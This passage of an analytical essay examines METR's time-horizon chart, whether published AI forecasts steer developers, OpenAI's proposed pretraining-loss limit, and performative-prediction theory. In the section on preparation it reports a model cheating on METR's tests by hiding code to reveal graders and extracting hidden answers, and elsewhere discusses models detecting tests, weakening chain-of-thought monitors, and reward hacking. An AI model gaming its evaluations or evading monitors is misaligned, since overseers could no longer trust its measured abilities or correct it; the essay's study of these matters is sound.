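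Investors read the chart too. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on," it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extended METR's seven-month doubling and expected agents to do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The next month, Opus 4.6 passed a working day on METR's 50% measure, but Grady and Huang were writing about agents that work reliably, which is a higher standard.

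An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025 that global stock markets depended on the chart. The post was presumably a joke, but it suggests that people inside the company knew how closely investors were watching the chart.

People who want AI development to slow down have also used the chart. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped win support for a slowdown from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Its overall effect could therefore be to speed up AI development or to slow it down. If the chart persuaded governments to restrict AI, it would be closer to Merton's suicidal prophecy than to a self-fulfilling one.

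Developers have started to report time horizons themselves. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Google each published an estimate of how long a task their models could complete in real work inside the company. Faisal reports that the estimates at 80% success were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. OpenAI also said that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, which it would have had little reason to disclose if it mainly wanted to look good on the chart.

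### Whether the chart drives progress

One critic of the chart, who wrote a task for METR's suite, is now less proud of that work. The critic thinks Moore's law was really a prescription for the chip industry, and that the time-horizon chart likewise both predicts progress and causes it. AI companies, their investors and their suppliers can profit from knowing that the curve is steep, but this knowledge is less useful to the public.

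The critic's main evidence is the Sequoia essay. Venture capitalists tend to copy one another, so an endorsement from such a prominent firm probably brought more money into AI. This argument doesn't depend on developers training on METR's tasks, or even aiming for a longer horizon. The critic believes they do aim for one and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress, but offers no evidence. The claim about funding is an inference from how investors usually behave, and the critic doesn't identify any investment that the chart brought about.

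One reader replied that METR published the chart only in March 2025, too late to affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. The horizon had already been doubling steadily for about six years before developers had a chart to follow.

A METR researcher, speaking only for themselves, responded to a similar complaint by saying that leading companies already believed AI could soon automate AI research and were openly aiming for it, but that the public didn't know this. Publishing the trend therefore mostly informed the public of what those companies already believed.

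The researcher also proposed a test of whether the chart's main effect was to draw investment into automated research. If it was, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic (better at acting on their own over many steps), business customers would be choosing suppliers by time horizon, and there would be public or leaked company roadmaps with targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher thought that planning the next step was much harder for time horizons than for chips, where a roadmap could specify what each supplier's machines would have to do.

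### Checking the test against the record

METR's staff would know whether companies were asking them for advice, and the researcher clearly implies that they weren't. The nearest thing on the public record is a guide for outside assessors that OpenAI supplied when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It explained how to run the model with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI evidently cared how testers ran its model, but testers need such instructions for a fair test.

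The second sign is hard to check because contracts with business customers are mostly private. Developers' stated goals are easier to check. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are dated targets like those in a roadmap, but they describe jobs that AI should be able to do, not the length of tasks it should complete.

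Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated." Anthropic crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its share prospectus that it might be about to reach this point. The threshold triggers safety measures and isn't a goal, but Anthropic can use it to track the automation of research without METR's unit.

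Companies do boast about how many hours their models can work. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. That figure is how long the model ran, whereas METR measures how long the work would take a person. Two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, a stronger model, was under five hours. Anthropic's choice of a similar-sounding but much larger figure is consistent with a company that wanted to advertise long tasks and had no particular interest in METR's chart.

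No public roadmap appears to name a time horizon as a target. This is only weak evidence that developers don't have one, because companies guard their plans closely and would probably keep such a target private. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of its research, for example, it said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The test also misses influence through investors, which worries the critic most. Suppose a fund reads the Sequoia essay and buys shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips. The chart would then have sped up AI development even if the company never consulted METR or mentioned a horizon in its roadmap. The effect on the largest developers was probably modest, since much of their spending follows from revenue and they don't seem short of money. A start-up with no product to sell would depend far more on what investors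 believe about the future.

### Wanting long-task ability without the chart

Another participant in the discussion, writing as an employee of an AI company, thought outsiders exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks, since most users ignore the scores. The employee said the company had been open about its reasons for caring about long tasks, especially in AI research, "but the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it."

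An employee would probably deny chasing the chart whether or not the denial was true. The admission is more informative, because a company that wants to automate its own research would need the abilities METR's suite tests even if the chart didn't exist.

To tell the two motives apart, one would have to look for choices that improve a model's place on the chart without attracting customers. METR ignores how long a model takes, but customers care about speed and usually about cost. A developer aiming for a higher place on the chart might release a slow, expensive model that solved a few more long tasks, even if hardly anyone wanted to use it. Nobody seems to have examined releases for this.

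The new judgment tasks provide a little evidence that developers concentrated on the kind of task in the original suite. When models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this unevenness could again come from reinforcement learning's need for checkable answers. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it, so developers are making some progress on work that the original chart didn't cover.

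### How easily a developer could prepare

During 2025 the time horizons of the best models passed through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Most of the suite's longer tasks came from a collection whose public documentation describes every task. The tasks in this range were mainly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning projects, so a developer would know what to practice.

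A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. One to four hours is two doublings, so if the 14 tasks were evenly spread there would be seven per doubling. Suppose that each additional task a model learns to solve moves its horizon past one more task. The horizon then rises by a factor of

2^(1/7) ≈ 1.10

At the original doubling time of seven months, solving one extra task would look like a month of progress. METR's curve uses results from every task and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so the effect would vary by task. But a developer wouldn't need much preparation to raise its model's measured time horizon.

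A few tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were security contests. Those failures helped bring its estimated horizon down to 59 minutes. The blogger who worked this out suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in hacking. The blogger didn't accuse developers of training for the chart, since they had other reasons to want models that were good at security and machine learning.

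METR has taken some precautions. It keeps many tasks private, which helps prevent contamination but not practice on similar tasks. It decided against publishing a leaderboard or coloring the points by company, so the chart draws less attention to who is ahead. It also added more long tasks, so each one now has less influence on the result. The METR researcher mentioned stronger measures, such as publishing results less often or seeking less publicity, but didn't find them appealing at present.

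None of these precautions stops a model from cheating during the test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had run with the same software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts to cheat. A model can cheat without its developer intending it, and METR thinks the wording of its own instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

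### What the hours mean

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that how long a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI well overall, but that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

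They warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch like this, where a small improvement in a model could produce a large jump in its horizon. But they don't dispute the exponential trend. Their own estimates of each model's ability, suitably rescaled, produced a plot almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good guide to ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

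The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats each time as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the line without changing its slope.

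If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer, and the chart's slope would understate growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November update are estimates, which leaves more room for such errors.

Naam argues more broadly that we can learn little about real work from the chart. He estimates that the best models in September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. But he got this estimate by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's own update found a horizon of about that length only at 50% success. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That is roughly 25 to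 45 times the internal figures from OpenAI and Google, in line with Naam's more careful comparisons of individual models. The gap is still large, and he finds that it has been growing.

### Faster than the line

Extending the original trend from one hour in March 2025 gives

1 hour × 2^(20 / 7) ≈ 7 hours

for November 2026, 20 months later. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is nearly four times as much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had noticed by August 2025 that the doubling time was getting shorter. His estimates, and METR's latest one, give quite different results over the same 20 months:

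| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Long-run trend to early 2025 | 7 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 47 hours |

The change of tasks can't easily explain the whole difference. It could do so only if METR had overestimated the human times on its new tasks almost fourfold, or if those tasks contained one of the flat stretches that Nguyen and Fithian describe. The earlier suite had also shown faster progress. The original trend predicted a horizon of about three hours by February 2026, and even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours.

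If developers had used the seven-month line as a schedule, they would have had little reason to pay for progress so far ahead of it. They may have followed an updated line instead, since METR added new models as they came out and the faster rate was visible by mid-2025. But an updated line speeds up whenever the industry does, so it is hard to tell whether it served as a target or only recorded the industry's progress.

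The numbers are more consistent with AI laboratories treating the trend line as a minimum pace. They may have aimed to beat it, much as chip makers beat the dates in their roadmaps.

The numbers fit equally well if no developer treated the chart as a target, and this explanation assumes less. Greenblatt's estimates, like Epoch AI's, put the start of the speed-up in 2024, before the chart existed. When METR published it, developers must already have been far along with many of the models they released in early 2025. The doubling time of those first months is enough to predict 23 of the 27 hours.

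Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of the extra speed. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets. Once it takes up a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so progress should slow down. If competition to beat the published line were responsible instead, there would be no particular reason for progress to slow at that point, so a slowdown would help tell the two explanations apart. One analysis of the January 2026 results predicted such a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but the November update shows no sign of it yet.

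A minimum pace should also affect laboratories that fall behind. They might hold back a weak model or rent extra chips to improve it before release. METR's chart is poor evidence of this because it concentrates on the leading models. The January revision left out some models that were too far behind at release to change the trend. Those models' release dates and their developers' budgets would be better evidence than the trend line.

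## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

Developers gain publicity and perhaps customers when their models do well on a benchmark. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published a curve to help developers agree on when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models and argued that developers should use it to set shared safety standards.

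Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. A rival that learned it was behind might work faster, so a curve meant to slow the industry could speed it up. He thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify publishing anyway.

### How a limit would work

Pachocki regards pretraining as a form of compression, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, where Pachocki says that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. Pachocki expects more of them when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

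Pachocki also expects such models to be harder to check. Developers rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He thinks these monitors will become less reliable, and that models will more often detect when they are being tested.

Developers would therefore promise not to let loss fall below an agreed value until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Once researchers reached the milestone, developers would agree on a lower value and a new milestone. Scaling laws let a company estimate a model's loss before training it, so the company could postpone a run that it expected to cross the limit.

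The milestone would be harder to define than the number. A company would presumably have to show that its new monitor catches behavior a model is trying to hide, even if the model knows about the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. OpenAI employees said they were not making a specific proposal yet.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

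OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitting two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

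In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time to a model it finished around March 2026. This fits the chart, since GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

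If gw is right, the recent rate includes a one-time catch-up and shouldn't last. An average over a longer period would then be a better guide. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, or about 0.057 a year. These figures come from a Chinese report, 机器之心 (Machine Heart), *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which also gives 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. Starting from that model, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range at very different times:

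| Rate that continues | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |
| GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | 7 months | 11 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

At the fastest rate, developers would have to agree on a limit and a milestone by about February 2027.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a speed-up to match the one in loss. Techkoll describes a METR research note of December 5 that offers a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of output to different degrees over time. If the hypothesis is right, the same fall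 in loss won't always bring the same gain in capability, which makes it hard to choose a value for the limit.

### Measuring loss the same way everywhere

Developers usually report loss per token, and their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with the negative logarithms of their probabilities adding up to 900 for each. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's range.

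This matters because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Manheim writes that a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. Developers could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees quickly said that adjusting would not be hard. Manheim complains that a company acting in good faith would not have left its competitors to ask for the adjustment. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

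OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another criticism is that the sample contains only code, which developers now emphasize more in training. This emphasis would lower a model's loss on code faster than its loss on other text.

An industry limit would need a test that every company could run. OpenAI can hardly give its private code to competitors, and if it did, the code might end up in their training data. Under a limit, though, developers would want to avoid this contamination, because it would make a model's loss look artificially low and bring the developer closer to having to stop.

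### Capability gains that loss misses

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit, partly because it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

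His evidence pairs each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and Machine Heart report these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
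| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A safety limit needs an upper bound, because it must guarantee that the models it permits are not too capable.

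The example is a weaker objection if the limit is meant to protect monitoring, as Pachocki's wording suggests. Much of o3's strength comes from written reasoning that a monitor can read. GPT-4.5 answers without a long chain of thought, so a limit that stopped it before o3 might have targeted the right danger.

### When developers want a worse number

Under a limit on pretraining loss, developers gain by making a model look worse than it is, because a company whose model appears to be safely above the permitted loss can keep training while its rivals wait. This is the opposite of the earlier case of published scores, where preparation and selective reporting both made a model look better than it was.

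Deliberate distortion would be easy. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model reserved 5% of its probability for a fragment that never occurs, every correct fragment would get only 95% of its usual probability, and loss would rise by

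−ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05

That would take OpenAI's unreleased model from 0.732 to about 0.783, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. At the recent rate, this would be a delay of about four months, and later training could easily remove the habit.

Kaplan is more concerned about choices that need not involve cheating. Machine Heart lists several from his post. A developer could change how it shrinks the model's updates near the end of training, add a training objective besides prediction, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. Each could raise measured loss without weakening the finished model. A company under a limit would have no reason to correct such a choice, and an auditor would struggle to prove intent.

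Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by letting it rise. Kaplan argues that a company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results. Manheim partly disagrees because he thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless the developer sabotages the model's predictions on the test data.

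Kaplan's argument about the cost of a worse product is weaker for unreleased models. In November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were well ahead of their public ones, and a limit is most important for models like these. A company could get a modest score to report by testing such a model with poor tools or little time to reason, and no customer would notice.

### Moving the work to reinforcement learning

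A limit on pretraining loss could also steer research. Kaplan expects that developers would train smaller, cheaper models and compensate with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not cover it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also highlights Kaplan's point that laboratories could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

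Kaplan thinks heavier reinforcement learning would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by the wrong means. He also reports how much bad behavior Anthropic's automated audits found in four models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehavior score |
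|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger pretrained models behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that they learn more general lessons from safety training. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize a test, so it may have behaved well because it detected the test. The comparison also leaves out the case he fears, a small model that has had far more reinforcement learning than usual.

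### What a limit could achieve

Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly capability would grow if loss stopped falling. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained models behind them in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a formula of this form:

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

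The constant c is how fast capability rises among models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier of downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Results were similar for code, web text and other material, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of code.

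If the estimate applied to the leading commercial models, a strict limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Developers would need about 23 months (16 to 34 across Ivanov's range) to make a year's worth of gains. Ivanov thinks that slowdown might still be worthwhile, but he is unsure whether the estimate applies to those models.

Goodhart's original warning applies here. Ivanov measured the relationship while developers were free to improve both pretraining and everything after it. Under a limit on pretraining loss, they would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than before. It could instead rise more slowly if reinforcement learning soon exhausts what a given pretrained model can do, but no developer has yet had to test this.

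### The case for loss, and the alternatives

Loss still has advantages over a benchmark. It summarizes broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they begin the reinforcement learning that might make a model dangerous. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

There is also evidence for the link to monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that models with lower loss can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this is a real risk, but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too and that restricting only pretraining would be riskier overall.

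Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Progress by a developer that switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning would then show up in the capability score. On the published figures, Anthropic would reach a limit on that score before OpenAI, because its best public model scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Kaplan therefore did not obviously choose a measure that favored his own company, although Anthropic tested its own models in a better setup than OpenAI's.

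Epoch AI acknowledges that the index would overestimate models whose developers optimized for its benchmarks. Under a limit, this error would be on the side of caution, and developers would have a reason to stop doing so. They would also have a new reason to hide their models' abilities, so someone outside the company would have to run the tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to what their own employees have. In METR's October study of Anthropic, the evaluators could publish their main conclusions and disclose whether these depended on redacted evidence. But a limit requires a yes-or-no answer, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

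Governments have tried to use computing power instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Machine Heart. Yet Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in a single run, because training methods are improving so quickly. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 operations.

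A limit on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid than a limit on each training run. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps because, if developers are barred from training a stronger model but can keep improving their methods, the gains accumulate and arrive together when the limit ends.

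His second choice is a delay before companies use new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a laboratory wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for AI research. Anthropic also said in November that it would postpone pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. A company can't shorten a delay by making its model look weaker, though outsiders would still need access to check when training ended and what the model did afterwards.

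## How steering changes what a forecast can tell us

OpenAI published its loss figures to change what developers do. Most people who extend a trend line only want to know what is coming, but developers may respond to their forecasts too. If that happens, the forecaster has to predict a future that the forecast helps to shape. Long before AI benchmarks existed, economists were arguing about whether anyone could do this reliably.

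### Whether a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. Two papers from 1954 showed that he was too pessimistic, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices and the other by Herbert Simon on election polls.

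Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates their argument with a single equation:

outcome = R(published forecast)

R describes how people respond to the forecast. The forecaster needs a number that R leaves unchanged. If the outcome is a percentage, it can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast goes from 0% to 100%, it must equal the forecast at some point, and that forecast will come true.

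The argument fails if people's response changes abruptly at some forecast level. Suppose a government would halt the largest training runs if forecasters predicted growth of 50% or more in some measure of AI capability. Growth would be 20% with the halt and 60% without it. Any forecast below 50% would be too low, and any forecast of 50% or more would be too high.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster needs to know R to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a real forecaster may never learn this. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

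Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers," who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits," who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits. AI developers could be either. A laboratory that buys more chips because it expects its rivals to do so is a tracker. A start-up that stays out of programming because it expects the big laboratories to dominate that field is a hermit. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one doesn't. Publishing the forecast lets people know what to expect of one another, much as the dates in the semiconductor roadmaps did.

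### Forecasts that settle down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People who use such models usually respond to these changes by retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the results of its predictions would not change it.

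Suppose a capability index would rise by 24 points a year if nobody forecast it, and that each point in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add 0.2 points. A forecaster who predicts 24 sees a rise of 28.8. If the forecaster predicts 28.8 the next year, the index rises by about 29.8. After a few more years, both the forecast and the outcome settle at

24 / (1 − 0.2) = 30

By then the forecaster has an excellent record and sees no sign of having influenced anything, although the index would rise by only 24 points without the forecast.

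If each point of forecast added more than one point of growth, the forecasts would keep rising instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles if the world responds mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise, it can fail to settle.

The stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues also consider a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% makes heads come up 77% of the time. That forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster who wants a good accuracy score may therefore gain by influencing the outcome.

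*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find forecasts that are right on average, even if people's response to a forecast changes abruptly, though they may have to choose between forecasts at random. In the example of the government halt, a forecaster could publish 49% about three-quarters of the time and 50% otherwise. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 49%, yet every forecast would be wrong by at least 11 points. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass much stricter checks of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly points out that stability can be an empty guarantee when predictions fulfill themselves.

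### A simple model of steering

One equation captures most of what matters for trend lines:

outcome = (1 − k) × undisturbed growth + k × published forecast

Undisturbed growth is what would have happened without the forecast, and k is how strongly developers steer toward it. In this version a low forecast slows developers down, whereas in the index example any forecast sped them up. If undisturbed growth is 30% and the forecaster publishes 40%, the results are:

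| k | Growth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (developers ignore the forecast) | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 35% | 5 points |
| 1 (developers match it exactly) | 40% | none |
| −0.5 (people work against it) | 25% | 15 points |

When k is 0.5, the error halves, though the forecaster knew nothing more. In general,

error = (1 − k) × (forecast − undisturbed growth)

If k is 1, a forecast of 20% or 80% would also have come true exactly, so a perfect record is no evidence of skill. k could be negative if a steep curve persuaded governments to restrict AI. A forecaster who correctly predicts 30% is right whatever k is, so steering improves the records only of forecasters who would otherwise have been wrong.

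Steering also reduces the effect of surprises. When k is 0.5, a lucky discovery that would add 10 points to undisturbed growth raises actual growth by only 5. An unusually steady trend would therefore be one sign of steering.

Real developers probably don't respond so evenly. A laboratory ahead of a published line has little reason to slow down, so k might be close to zero when the forecast is low and larger when it is high. The line would then set a minimum pace, as it seems to have done for chip makers.

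### When people change how they respond

The value of k can also change over time. Robert Lucas gave the classic argument for expecting such changes in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The economic models of the day implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that these models described how people had behaved under past policies. Under a new policy, people would form new expectations and behave differently, so a model could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

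Lucas also noticed that forecasters kept their models accurate by often re-estimating their equations and correcting each new forecast by the size of their recent errors. He thought this worked over short periods because people usually adapt slowly, but that errors over long periods could still be unlimited.

Some forecasters who use METR's chart replace the seven-month doubling time with a shorter one. The updated line may be a good guide to the next model, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if developers agreed to cap pretraining loss, because they would then change how they build models.

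### What each effect does to a forecast

Suppose that, undisturbed, models would gain 12 points in a year on a benchmark and the same amount in every kind of real work. A forecaster publishes a figure of 20, and developers close half the gap. The consequences depend on how they do it:

| Developers' response | Gain in published score | Real gain in the tested skill | Real gain in other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
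| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Steering of pace | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Steering of direction | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Preparation | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Selective reporting | 16 | 12 | 12 |

Any one of the four effects halves the error in the score forecast, from 8 points to 4. If a forecaster also used the figure of 20 to predict real ability across all skills, steering of pace would halve that error too. Steering of direction would improve the forecast for the tested skill, but the forecast would be 12 points too high for the others. Preparation and selective reporting would improve the forecaster's public record but leave the error in real ability at 8 points.

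Some of these effects are hard to sustain. A laboratory that starts a training run three months early gets its next model sooner, but it must also start the following run early to stay ahead of its old schedule. The gains from selective reporting run out faster, because each extra variant adds less than the one before, as in the earlier Chatbot Arena calculation.

Preparation can last longer, but it has to keep growing. In the example, it adds 4 points in the first year, and developers must add another 4 every year to keep the score rising by 16. After five years, the score overstates the skill by 20 points. If developers then run out of ways to prepare, the yearly gain in the score falls from 16 to 12. A forecaster would see progress slow by a quarter, even though the skill was still improving by 12 points a year, as before.

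This matters most to forecasters who treat a particular score as the point at which AI can do a job. Suppose that models now score 20, that this reflects their real skill, and that a job requires a skill of 80. Models will reach a score of 80 in three years and nine months, but they will take five years to reach a skill of 80. A forecaster could predict the score perfectly and still expect the job to be automated 15 months too soon.

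### How well technology trends hold up

The best general test of trend extrapolation covers the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, repeatedly took six years of past costs, projected the average yearly change forward, and compared the result with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

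If costs follow a trend with random shocks, the average squared error of such a forecast should grow roughly in proportion to

h + h² / m

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses. The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate along the way, and the second from having measured the trend imperfectly. The real errors grew at about this rate, although they were larger than independent shocks would produce because good and bad years tended to come in runs. With m equal to 5, a typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one.

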